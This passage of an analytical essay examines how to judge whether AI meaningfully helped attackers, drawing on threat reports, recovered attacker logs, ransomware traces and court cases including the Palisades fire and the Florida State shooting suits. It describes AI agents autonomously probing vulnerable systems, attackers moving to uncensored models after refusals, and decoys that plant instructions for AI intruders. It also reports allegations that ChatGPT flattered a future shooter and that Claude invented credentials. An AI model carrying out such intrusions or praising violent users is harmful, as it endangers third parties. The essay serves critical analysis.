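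An AI company mostly can't see what its users do with other tools. One user in the February report asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Gemini, and OpenAI knew this only because the user mentioned Gemini. An attacker who switches to another model after a ban no longer appears in the company's logs. The company may then report that it disrupted the operation, when it knows only that the operation stopped using its product.

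Evidence of the final outcome usually has to come from outside the AI company. In another of OpenAI's scam cases, the FBI and a law firm that the scammers had impersonated issued public warnings. These confirmed that the scam was real but didn't show how much of it depended on ChatGPT.

### Warnings that advertise and embarrass

AI companies have an interest in what their reports conclude. After a US senator expressed alarm about GTG-1002, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies being regulated. Meta was a competitor, so LeCun wasn't neutral either.

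When a company warns that its model is dangerous in the wrong hands, it also advertises how capable the model is. In its report, Anthropic recommends a product it sells, by urging security teams to try AI for defence and mentioning that its own investigators used Claude extensively.

But the report was also embarrassing for Anthropic. The company told customers that spies had fooled Claude with a cover story and used it to break into government agencies. It also disclosed that Claude had invented credentials, which is poor advertising for a model. Anthropic felt the need to explain why it continues to release such models.

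OpenAI may instead be tempted to understate AI's role. When it concludes that a tweet succeeded because of followers and not AI, the conclusion may be correct, but it also makes the company look vigilant and its product look fairly harmless.

None of this shows that either company is wrong. But as with offenders' accounts, statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Anthropic had little reason to volunteer that its model made up results, or that better detection may explain part of its main finding, so those admissions are more convincing than its 80 to 90% figure.

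Anthropic states that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Readers can therefore learn little from a run of alarming cases about how common such cases are.

### How sure a company is about who did it

Threat reports usually spend more effort on actor attribution than on causal attribution. They borrow their vocabulary from intelligence agencies, which rate the probability of a conclusion separately from the evidence for it. In the US system, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. A confidence level (low, moderate or high) describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst with excellent but conflicting sources could have high confidence that something is only 60% probable. AI companies use similar words but don't always define them.

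OpenAI judged that the accounts behind the recruitment emails "likely" originated in China, although the senders claimed to be from a consulting firm in Hong Kong. The users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which is useful evidence for the mainland because simplified characters are standard there, while Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. They were also active mostly during mainland business hours, but Hong Kong is in the same time zone, so the hours have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and don't help distinguish between the two places.

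In the Cambodian romance scam, OpenAI went as far as saying "very likely". Some users had told ChatGPT that they were scam workers in Cambodia and had given their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

Attribution can also be incomplete. The person using an account may work for an organisation, which may be acting for a client or a government. Anthropic traced the 70 fake news sites to the advertising agency, but it could not confirm who had paid for the articles and found no evidence that any government directed them. Even the person using the account can be misidentified. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access keys for a month, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

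The November 2025 report calls GTG-1002 Chinese state-sponsored without publishing the evidence. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China does not support hacking. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the campaign more cautiously, as "suspected state-sponsored".

How much difference the AI probably made also depends on who the attackers were. Suppose a group using Claude breaks into 5 of 30 targets. A state agency's trained hackers might have broken into 4 without it, so by the simple formula the probability of necessity is (5 − 4)/5, or 20%. Two of the people behind another Chinese espionage operation in the September report were undergraduates. A group like theirs might have broken into only 1 without Claude, which would make the probability 80%, even though Claude's log could look the same in both cases.

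## Logs and traces recovered from attackers

A log recovered from an attacker's own device or server may cover several companies' models and the work the attacker did without AI, which no AI company can see. But attackers delete things, so the record usually has gaps.

### A hacker exposed by an AI agent

In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had delegated part of the work to an AI agent. The agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek and received instructions through the messaging app Telegram. While following one of them, it accidentally exposed the hacker's whole workspace to the internet, including scripts, target lists and its own session logs.

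The most detailed log covers one session on 7 May 2026. The hacker set a task, and Unit 42 recovered no further instructions. The agent chose a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations online. It identified one as vulnerable, but that system's settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten families of products and switched to n8n, a program for automating routine work. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n systems visible in China and probed about 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the attack also needed a setting that the agent could not find on those three or on about 50 others. The log ends there, with no system breached.

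The hacker also attacked other products by hand, using custom scripts and a search engine for internet-connected systems. In these attacks, the hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

This account includes the failed attempts and the reason for each failure, whereas most accounts of AI in cyberattacks start from a break-in and look back for the AI. The same person also carried out both the AI attacks and the manual ones, so differences in skill, money and motive can't easily explain the results, as they could if one gang used AI and another didn't. If the manual attacks involved no AI, then AI was not necessary for any of the 14 confirmed successes. An investigator who had found only the DeepSeek logs and the stolen data on the same server might well have assumed that the AI attacks had produced the data. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI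 for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a database entry, attributes the stolen data to the manual attacks, although its title mentions only the AI.

### Why it is not a randomised comparison

The hacker chose which jobs to give the agent rather than assigning them at random. The agent attacked Chinese systems more or less indiscriminately, while the hacker spent days on a government body in Malaysia. They also tried to exploit different flaws. The agent may have failed because it was a poor hacker, or because it happened to pick flaws that can rarely be exploited in practice.

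The sample is also small. The agent found four systems running vulnerable versions and failed against all four, which is consistent with a true success rate as high as 60%. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the manual and autonomous work, so the hacker's 14 successes amount to about 3%. Someone with a 3% chance per target would get nothing from 50 targets about 22% of the time. The agent's failures therefore don't establish that it was worse per target than the hacker.

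AI may also have helped with the manual work. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders used for developing exploits, and had switched off the storage of its responses. Unit 42 found no Codex chat logs. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign, which leaves open whether Codex helped with anything else. The hacker also ran a news service that used DeepSeek to pick out newly published flaws worth exploiting, so AI may have chosen some of the flaws that the hacker exploited by hand. The hacker had deleted a list of further targets, so nobody knows how many other attempts there were or how they went.

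Unit 42 estimates that the agent did in minutes what would have taken hundreds of hours of manual analysis. That comparison seems generous, because the hacker already had scripts for finding targets, and a script can check the software version on 40 machines in far less time than that. The agent did save some effort, but the effort it saved went toward systems that it couldn't get into.

### A doubling without a baseline

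In August 2026 the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 made a much broader claim about DeepSeek, telling Bloomberg that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks and to develop malware. According to Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs from hackers working for the Chinese government. One group had used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another had used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third had used a Chinese model that TeamT5 thought was probably DeepSeek.

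The scripts and logs are good evidence that these groups used AI, but they don't show that attacks doubled. TeamT5 published that claim without a count of attacks before or after, dates for the comparison, or a definition of an attack.

Even a well-documented doubling might have happened without AI. Li (2025), in *Taiwan Reports Cyberattacks Doubled in 2024, Mostly From China*, reports that attacks on Taiwan's government network more than doubled in 2024, to 2.4 million a day, before DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, gives the official figure for 2025 as 2.63 million a day, a rise of about 10%. These figures don't refute TeamT5's claim, because they count attempts against one network and the claim is about the output of particular groups. But attack counts can evidently double without DeepSeek and rise only slightly in a year when hackers had it.

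A fairer test would compare groups that adopted DeepSeek with similar groups that didn't. Suppose the adopters went from 100 attacks a month to 220 while the others went from 100 to 180. Of the adopters' 120 extra attacks, 80 would probably have happened without AI, so the estimated uplift is 40 attacks a month. TeamT5 may have the data for this comparison, but it hasn't published one.

More attacks don't necessarily mean more break-ins. If attempts double and the success rate halves, the number of break-ins stays the same. In one log recovered by Talos, Cisco's research group, a model helped an operator try around 1.9 million passwords, and none worked.

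### Prompt logs and the attacker's skill

Talos published that case in August 2026 in an analysis of prompt logs, the records of conversations that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor leave on a user's machine. Its main finding about uplift was that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI.

One novice, who didn't seem to understand much programming, asked for software to flood websites with traffic until they go offline, and the model wrote a working version. The novice then complained that hijacked devices weren't connecting properly, couldn't diagnose the problem, and had to keep coaxing the model to continue. The model started to object only after it had delivered the basic tool. By then the novice seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

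This log is evidence that the model gave relevant help and that the novice used it. Whether the novice gained a new capability depends on what else was available. Beginners on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied got more from ready-made scripts than from AI, so this novice might have done better with a downloaded tool.

"Skill" also needs to be defined more narrowly. Another of Talos's subjects knew a great deal about sending bulk email but much less about software. A model built and ran most of this person's mailing platform, which supported tens of millions of records, and Talos concluded that AI had significantly expanded their practical reach. But the signatures that verify an email's origin failed throughout the recorded period, Gmail began limiting the messages, and the model spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing its own earlier work. AI partly made up for the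 weak programming skills of someone who already knew the bulk email business.

Skilled people getting better results with AI doesn't mean that AI helped them more. If AI raises skilled attackers' success rate from 60% to 70% and novices' from 0% to 10%, skill still explains most of the difference in results, but AI adds 10 points in both groups. Talos also seems to have judged people's skill partly from the same logs that recorded their results. If so, people whose tools came out badly were more likely to be rated novices, which would make the link between skill and results look stronger than it is.

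Some recovered logs don't support even the third of the five claims, that the attacker used the help in the act. One operation hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 machines connected at once and confirmed payments to the operator. The operator's servers held many traces of AI use, but the recovered conversations were about administration and other development work, and Talos found no direct connection between them and the mining software.

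Talos says it has these logs because "actors make mistakes". Other investigators found thousands of screenshots from a small Chinese hacking company on a shared drive that anyone could open. More careful attackers leave less behind. Suppose 100 skilled attackers and 100 novices all use AI, and investigators find logs from 5% of the skilled attackers and 30% of the novices. Then 30 of the 35 logs will come from novices, and investigators might conclude that AI is mainly a beginner's tool. Talos found some very capable users, so skilled attackers are sometimes careless too, but Talos doesn't say how many logs it has or how many people they came from. Attackers who never use AI leave no prompt logs, so the collection also has no comparison group.

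### Telling a person from a program

Investigators often have only what an attacker left on the victim's machines. In September 2026, criminals using the 3AM ransomware broke into a group of British schools and encrypted 37 computers. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* explains how the security company Bitdefender concluded that a person and an AI model had shared the work.

The main clue to AI use was the timing of retries after commands failed. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one part 49 seconds after that, and rewrote the whole command for a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of how much had changed, while moving to a new task took minutes. Bitdefender interprets this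 as a person choosing each task and a model handling the retries. The commands also used a login method that didn't match the software's documentation, a mistake typical of a model working from memory, and included numbered revisions and labelled output.

This is a better argument than speed alone, because ordinary scripts are fast too. But an experienced criminal with notes from earlier attacks could paste in a complete alternative as quickly as a small correction. As an invented example, suppose the pattern is 60% likely if a model handled the retries and 10% likely if a person did. The likelihood ratio is 6. If prepared notes raise the second figure to 30%, the ratio falls to 2. Baciu acknowledges that Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so it could not identify the model or rule out a person copying text back and forth.

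The delays were long enough for a person to copy and paste. In another case, known as JADEPUFFER, an agent reportedly diagnosed a failed login, fixed the cause and confirmed access in about 31 seconds. Yet Trend Micro, a security company that retold the case, conceded, "A person could have done all of this".

Even if Bitdefender is right about the AI, the attack needed no skill or money that the criminals lacked, in its researchers' judgement, according to Coker (2026) in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*. That would mean no capability uplift, though the model may have saved some tedious work. Northwave's response team reached the opposite conclusion about a different ransomware attack in *How AI Is Changing the Ransomware Kill Chain* (2026), finding that AI had expanded what the attacker could do as well as speeding them up. Both could be right about their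 own cases, but confirming either judgement would require knowing what the same attackers could do before they had AI, and traces from a single attack rarely contain that.

### Code that looks like a model wrote it

Investigators also look at the style of malware, because models tend to write tidy code with a comment explaining each step, and many criminals don't. But *Style, Not Self* (2026) finds that language models asked to identify who wrote a piece of code rely on surface cues, which are easy to change. Plenty of public code now comes from AI, so a criminal who copies some of it may leave a model's comments in the malware without having used a model. A skilled group might even want its code to look as if a beginner wrote it with a chatbot. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that attackers could fake the behavioural signs as well.

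Correctly identifying AI in code doesn't establish who wrote the code or why. The security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, and one of its researchers believed that criminals were already using it. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that it was a prototype from New York University. The program did use a language model, and ESET stood by that part of its finding, but no criminals or victims were involved.

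Decoy systems can provide firmer evidence, and claims made without it may have to be withdrawn. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the MIT Sloan School of Management had to withdraw a working paper that attributed about 80% of recorded ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. Critics complained that the paper offered no proof. Even an accurate figure would support only the first of the five claims, that the attackers used a model.

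A decoy is a fake target that contains text meant for a language model, such as an instruction that a person would ignore. An intruder that obeys it is very probably an AI agent. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reviews this research, which began in late 2024. But agents can learn to recognise decoys. One agent correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included specific clues, and 19% of the time without them. Like recovered logs, decoys will therefore tend to catch less careful users of AI.

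### Attacks that AI made worse

Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, argues that relying on AI has often weakened attacks. In a November 2026 talk, she called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense" (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). Proofpoint frequently finds malware that doesn't run, or whose comments describe something quite different from what the code does.

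Her best example is a group that Proofpoint calls TA4903, which had long sent convincing emails impersonating US government bodies. After it adopted AI, its messages stopped matching their subject lines and attachments, and some were blank. Comparing one group with its own past is more informative than collecting bad emails from unknown senders, but it still can't exclude other changes, such as the loss of a good writer.

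Proofpoint may also be seeing the worst AI output, because investigators recognise AI use from errors such as a blank email or a mismatched comment. A well-written AI email looks like the work of a competent person. If 100 of 1,000 AI-written emails are obviously botched and investigators recognise only those, every email they label as AI will be a bad one.

Lower quality doesn't rule out throughput uplift either. If the group sends 1,000 careful emails and 1% fool someone, it gets 10 victims. If AI lets it send 10,000 worse emails and 0.5% succeed, it gets 50. Larson accepts that AI has increased the speed and scale of campaigns, so her evidence mainly counts against capability uplift.

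### Models that leave no company log

Traces and recovered logs matter more when attackers run downloadable models on their own computers, because the model's maker then has no record of the conversation. An investigator who can't access the attacker's computer has only evidence from the victim.

A hosted model can be almost as hard to investigate. The hacker in the Unit 42 case used DeepSeek through its own online service, so the company could have kept logs. But Lee points out that Chinese AI companies don't report criminal use of their products. OpenAI, by contrast, could tell Unit 42 something about the same hacker's requests.

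Lee also describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems in which up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. Dream, the Israeli security company that investigated, could not determine which model the agents used. Without knowing the model, nobody can tell which company to ask for logs, or test whether a different model would have done as well.

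Recovered logs can also show what happened after a model refused. Talos saw one person give up on a model that refused and move to an uncensored one, which did the work. The first model's maker would see only the refusal, and might reasonably conclude that AI had not helped.

If investigators can identify a downloadable model, they can obtain the same version and test whether it can perform the step in question, even years later, whereas a company may have changed or withdrawn a hosted model by then.

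### Investigators with something to sell

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Unit 42's report recommends Palo Alto Networks products both before and after its analysis. Bitdefender sells security agents and advises readers to install one on every machine. Executives of another vendor, Safe Security, co-wrote the paper that MIT Sloan withdrew.

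Companies can also have a commercial reason to play down what AI has changed. Larson's advice that defence "is going to remain the same" suits a company with established products, while a company launching an AI service benefits from talk of a new era. Companies' omissions can matter as much as their claims. After most attacks, only the victim and perhaps the firm it hired hold the evidence, and neither has to publish any of it.

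Readers can partly protect themselves by checking a company's conclusions against its own evidence. Unit 42 concluded that AI had let the hacker "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the campaigns. But in its published list of autonomous and manual attacks, every confirmed success was manual.

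## Court records: criminal trials and suits against AI companies

Court records are often excellent evidence of what someone typed into a chatbot. Witnesses testify under oath and each side can challenge the other's evidence, whereas nobody cross-examines the analysts behind a security company's report. But court records may not show what AI contributed to a crime, because courts answer legal questions, and a jury can usually convict a person without considering whether AI made any difference.

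### The Palisades fire and 8,000 chats

On 1 January 2025 a brush fire started above Pacific Palisades, in Los Angeles. Fire crews thought they had put it out, but it smouldered underground for nearly a week until strong winds revived it. The revived fire, known as the Palisades fire, killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of homes. Federal prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, of starting the first fire.

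Rinderknecht's ChatGPT history took up much of the first trial, in June 2026. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that investigators had collected more than 8,000 interactions. The lead agent testified that Rinderknecht used the chatbot as a "diary", complaining about loneliness, inequality and the rich. *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that months before the fire, he also asked it for pictures of a city in flames and swore at it when it replied that the scene was too violent.

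Judge Anne Hwang admitted the ChatGPT records as evidence of the defendant's possible motive, state of mind or intent, but told the jurors that the records were not evidence of the central arson claims. Federal arson law requires proof that the defendant acted maliciously, so his intent mattered, but it made no difference whether ChatGPT had helped him. His request for a picture was as useful to the prosecutors when ChatGPT objected as when it drew the picture.

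While Rinderknecht was trying to call 911, he asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes cause a fire, according to an investigator's affidavit described in *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire* (Paoletto, 2026). ChatGPT answered yes, but the fire was already burning, so the answer can't have helped him start it.

It is hard to tell from the question whether the man asking it had started a fire with a cigarette, with a lighter, or not at all. A man who had dropped a cigarette might ask it, but so might a man who had used a lighter and wanted an innocent explanation on record, or a worried smoker who had done neither. The affidavit ruled out a cigarette as the cause, and the defence lawyer, Steven Haney, said that prosecutors had always blamed a lighter until they raised a cigarette theory at the retrial.

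A large archive of messages can also make a harmless person look dangerous. If such a person writes something alarming in one message out of every 1,000, an investigator who reads 8,000 of their messages should expect to find about eight alarming ones. A few alarming quotations are therefore weak evidence that the writer is dangerous.

More specific messages are stronger evidence because fewer people write them. The agent testified that Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT for the address of DoorDash's chief executive and said he was going to kill him. But the agent dated those prompts to the summer of 2025, months after the fire, so they are weaker evidence of what Rinderknecht was thinking on New Year's Eve.

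The first jury deadlocked, with ten of the twelve jurors voting not guilty. One of the ten told reporters that she talked to ChatGPT all the time and was angry that prosecutors attacked Rinderknecht's character "for just being human" (Futterman, *Palisades fire arson case ends in mistrial*, 2026). On 20 November 2026, after a 14-day retrial, a second jury convicted him on two counts. His sentencing is set for 17 March 2027, and he faces between five and 40 years in prison (IBTimes UK, *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*, 2026).

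The conviction can't safely be attributed to the chat logs. *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) reports that jurors at the retrial named Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence. The two juries also heard the case presented differently, and a guilty verdict doesn't include the jury's reasons.

ChatGPT may have helped Rinderknecht hide evidence. About a week after investigators interviewed him and seized his devices, he asked it how to make sure he had deleted everything from an iCloud account. Investigators never recovered the account's full contents. That looks like uplift, but he could have found instructions for deleting files in many other places, and the charges did not require the jury to consider this help.

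### Allegations, exhibits, pleas and findings

In another California case, authorities said AI played a part in preparing the attack itself. In May 2025, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs injured four people and killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying chemicals to Bartkus. According to their complaint, records from an AI chat program show that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions.

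This describes what Bartkus was looking for, but not what the program answered, whether the answer was right or whether he used it. Park died in custody that June, before trial, so no jury examined the claim.

News stories about such cases often blur together four things that deserve very different amounts of trust:

- An allegation is something that one side says it will prove. An investigator may have sworn to it, as in the Palm Springs complaint, but nobody has yet challenged it.
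- An exhibit is an item that a judge lets the jury see. A chat log can be a genuine exhibit and still prove only that someone typed the words, and the judge may limit what jurors can infer from it, as Hwang did.
- A guilty plea is an admission of the offence, usually after bargaining over which facts to admit. If Park had pleaded guilty to supplying chemicals, the plea would have established nothing about how Bartkus used a chatbot.
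- A finding is what a judge or jury decides after hearing the evidence. A verdict of guilty is a finding on the elements of the crime, the facts that the law requires prosecutors to prove, and on nothing else.

AI is rarely one of the elements a prosecutor must prove. A person who builds a bomb and sets it off is guilty whether the instructions came from a chatbot, a library or the army. Someone who follows useless instructions may still be guilty of an attempt. A prosecutor who set out to prove that the crime depended on AI would be trying to prove more than the law requires, and might also encourage jurors to blame the software instead of the defendant.

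The question of uplift matters more when the AI company is the suspect. Even then, Florida's law on aiding a crime is so broad that the criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State shooting could in principle lead to a conviction without settling whether there was uplift.

### What ChatGPT is said to have done at Florida State

People who sue for damages have to prove that the defendant caused their loss. In May 2026, Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed in the Florida State shooting, blamed OpenAI in a lawsuit. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued the company in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). The claims about what ChatGPT contributed fall into three groups, and each needs a different counterfactual.

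According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the authorities say ChatGPT told Phoenix Ikner, the accused student, that an attack can get more media attention if children are involved. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) urges readers to consider the alternatives to getting such information from ChatGPT. Claims that ChatGPT gave Ikner information should be judged against what he could have found with a search engine, and OpenAI's reply that the information was public is a strong one. The remark about children also does not seem to have determined the target, since the attack took place at a university.

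IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention* reports the lawsuit's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner, and that it "flattered" and "praised" him over several months while he talked about his loneliness and depression, Nazism and earlier mass shootings. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged harmful or illegal activity. The public availability of facts doesn't answer this allegation, because a search engine doesn't praise anyone. Judging it requires estimating what Ikner would have done without any praise from ChatGPT, which is much harder than checking what he could have looked up elsewhere. The randomised trials don't help, since they measured skill and not the will to do harm.

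The claimants allege that OpenAI failed to intervene and that ChatGPT did not "connect the dots" when Ikner raised suicide, terrorism and mass shootings. The relevant comparison is with a world in which Ikner still had ChatGPT, but it ended the conversations or OpenAI alerted the police. The claimants would have to show that this would probably have stopped him.

Reason argues that each question on its own could have come from someone harmless, such as a student afraid of school shootings. That is true, and if 10,000 people a month ask something similar and one of them is planning an attack, reporting them all would give the police 9,999 false leads. The suit has a better argument about the combination of questions, because far fewer people raise all of these subjects over several months. Whether the combination was distinctive enough to justify a call to the police depends on how many other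 users had similar histories, a number only OpenAI could supply.

In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of the Florida State suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October a victim's widow told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

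A judge considering a request to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. If OpenAI loses, or wins because it had no duty to warn, the judge will not have decided whether ChatGPT made a difference.

Claimants may also argue that a chatbot is a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a different company's chatbot, a federal court in Florida accepted that product liability law might apply (George Mason University slides, 2026). Claimants could then win without proving that the company was careless, but they would still have to prove that the defect caused their injury.

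### When a state sues

In June 2026, Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a civil case separate from the state's criminal investigation. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling did not decide whether the accusations are true.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

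Dickerson describes Florida's claims as consumer protection, and the eight states' main accusation is of the same kind. A company can mislead its customers about a product's safety even if no particular death depended on the product. To prove deception, a state would need to compare what OpenAI promised with what ChatGPT did. The violent cases, like the covert tests, are relevant as examples of what it did. If the states win, that will be good evidence that OpenAI's promises were false, but only weak evidence that ChatGPT gave anyone uplift.

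### How sure, and what kind of cause

Criminal prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to put a number on this, though people often suggest a probability above 90%. In most civil cases the claimant only has to show that their case is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in American courts, the preponderance of the evidence.

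The criminal and civil standards of proof set how sure a court must be, not how much AI must have helped. A jury could be 99% sure that a chatbot saved an attacker ten minutes, or 55% sure that the whole attack depended on it. Only the second finding would give victims a claim, even though the jury would be far less sure of it.

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The probability of necessity is the probability that it would not have. In a civil case, the claimant needs this probability to be above one half.

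A harm can have many but-for causes. The Palisades fire would not have happened without the New Year's fire, or if crews had put that earlier fire out completely. This is partly why thousands of residents still want the city and the state to pay, even though a jury has convicted the man who started the New Year's fire, IBTimes UK reports. Similarly, a gunman's guilt does not by itself clear an AI company. But courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether a later criminal's own decision should relieve the company of responsibility.

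The but-for test gives an odd result when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, each can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. Many courts therefore ask instead whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

A claimant might try to use this rule against the argument that the gunman could have searched the web. If he consulted both a website and a chatbot, and each gave him everything he needed, his case is close to that of the two fires. If he used only the chatbot, the website is like a fire that nobody lit, and it is much less clear that the rule would help. His search history could therefore be as important as his chat log.

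In *Gooding v. University Hospital* (1984), a medical case, Florida's Supreme Court held that a patient's family must show that proper care would more likely than not have saved the patient. Under that rule, a family whose relative lost a 40% chance of survival recovers nothing. If judges apply the rule to the Florida State suits, plaintiffs who can show only a 40% chance that ChatGPT was necessary for the harm would also recover nothing.

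### The doubling of risk

Courts have had to decide individual cases from group figures before, mostly in cases about drugs and chemicals. Their rule of thumb is that a claimant with no other evidence must show that the exposure more than doubled the risk. By the simple formula, the probability of necessity is above one half only if the risk more than doubled.

In 1995 a US federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a drug for morning sickness. The families had to show that the drug more than doubled the likelihood of birth defects, and they lost. A ratio of 1.5, as in the earlier example of 12 successes with AI and 8 without, would fail the same test.

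For chatbots this is still only an analogy. The reported arguments in the Florida State cases are about duty, foreseeability and free speech, not ratios. Nobody has measured how often people with and without ChatGPT commit mass shootings. A simple comparison would be of little use, because users and non-users differ in age and much else, and shootings are too rare to give a stable ratio.

The rule can also apply to the number of victims. Eight people were killed or wounded at Florida State. Suppose, for illustration, that advice from a chatbot made an attack more deadly, and that without it the gunman would have hit four people. If nothing shows which four, each of the eight victims has a 50% chance of having been hit because of the advice, just short of what the rule requires. If he would have hit only three without the advice, each victim's chance is 62.5%, and all eight could win, including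 the three who would have been hit anyway.

Some epidemiologists, including Sander Greenland, object that the rule of doubling ignores timing. If ten people were each going to carry out an attack within the next decade, and AI made each of them do it a year sooner, there would be ten attacks in the decade with or without AI. The ratio would be 1, and AI would appear to have had no effect. But the attacks would happen on different days and hit different people, so a victim's family could accurately say that their relative would be alive if the attacker had not had AI.

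A ratio below 2 doesn't necessarily end a case, because a court can also consider evidence about the individual, such as a log in which the attacker fails, gets an answer and then succeeds. A claimant without such a log has to rely on group figures, if any exist.

### Evidence in the defendant's hands

The defendant often holds the best evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, list seven things that AI companies usually have and the people challenging them usually lack:

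- the model itself, or the ability to test it
- the data used to train and evaluate it
- internal documents about how the company designed it
- logs of how people have used it
- expertise
- computing power
- software and other infrastructure for running tests

A court may refuse to order a company to hand over evidence until the claimant shows why it is needed, but the claimant can't show that without seeing some of the evidence. As a result, many cases are dismissed or settled before trial.

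TrueAllele is a program that analyses DNA samples. Courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 cases where someone contested access to it. In one of the exceptions, *State v. Pickett*, the New Jersey court noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies offered as proof that it worked. The defence could also cite FST, a similar program in which an audit had found a hidden design choice that exaggerated the likelihood of guilt. That audit was possible only because another judge had ordered the release of FST's code.

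The main cases that Cen and colleagues discuss concern copyright, insurance, visas, sentencing and DNA, and none involves someone using AI to hurt others. In most of them, the claimant objects to the system's own output. The figure of 21 in 24 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a shooting victim will be refused a chat log. The Florida State claimants are better placed in one respect, because prosecutors already have Ikner's conversations. But they will probably need OpenAI's help to find out whether its systems flagged him, what its staff knew about similar users, and how the version of ChatGPT he used responds to the same messages.

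The version of the model that the person used may no longer be running, because companies retire models, and users may have deleted their chats. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI appealed on privacy grounds. The newspaper's lawyers also spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines the company provided, but some of their results were erased, and each side blamed the other. Few families suing an AI company could afford to repeat that much work.

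Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. First, the judge considers access only if the claimant could not prove the case with the evidence they already have, but could with everything the company has. Second, the judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the company, and compares the result with the same ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. For example, a request with a benefit of 100 and a risk of 20 has a ratio of 5. It would pass if the minimum access had a benefit of 40 and a risk of 10, because that ratio is only 4. Third, the company may offer a less sensitive alternative that works equally well, such as supervised testing instead of a copy of the model.

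The numbers in that example are invented, and real judges would struggle to find better ones. The first step is a bigger problem for claims of uplift, because the evidence of what a gunman would have done without ChatGPT is in his browser history, his notebooks and the memories of people who knew him, not in OpenAI's files. A company could argue that the claimant could not prove but-for causation even with all of the company's records, so the request should fail. That argument is weaker when the claim is about OpenAI's failure to act, because its records would show what it knew and when.

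*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) adds that expert witnesses can find fault or defect hard to prove because some AI systems are opaque and unpredictable, even when the defendant cooperates and hands over its documentation, training data and logs. Misuse cases also require explaining a person's choices, which access to the model does not make any clearer.

### Which cases reach court, and who wants what

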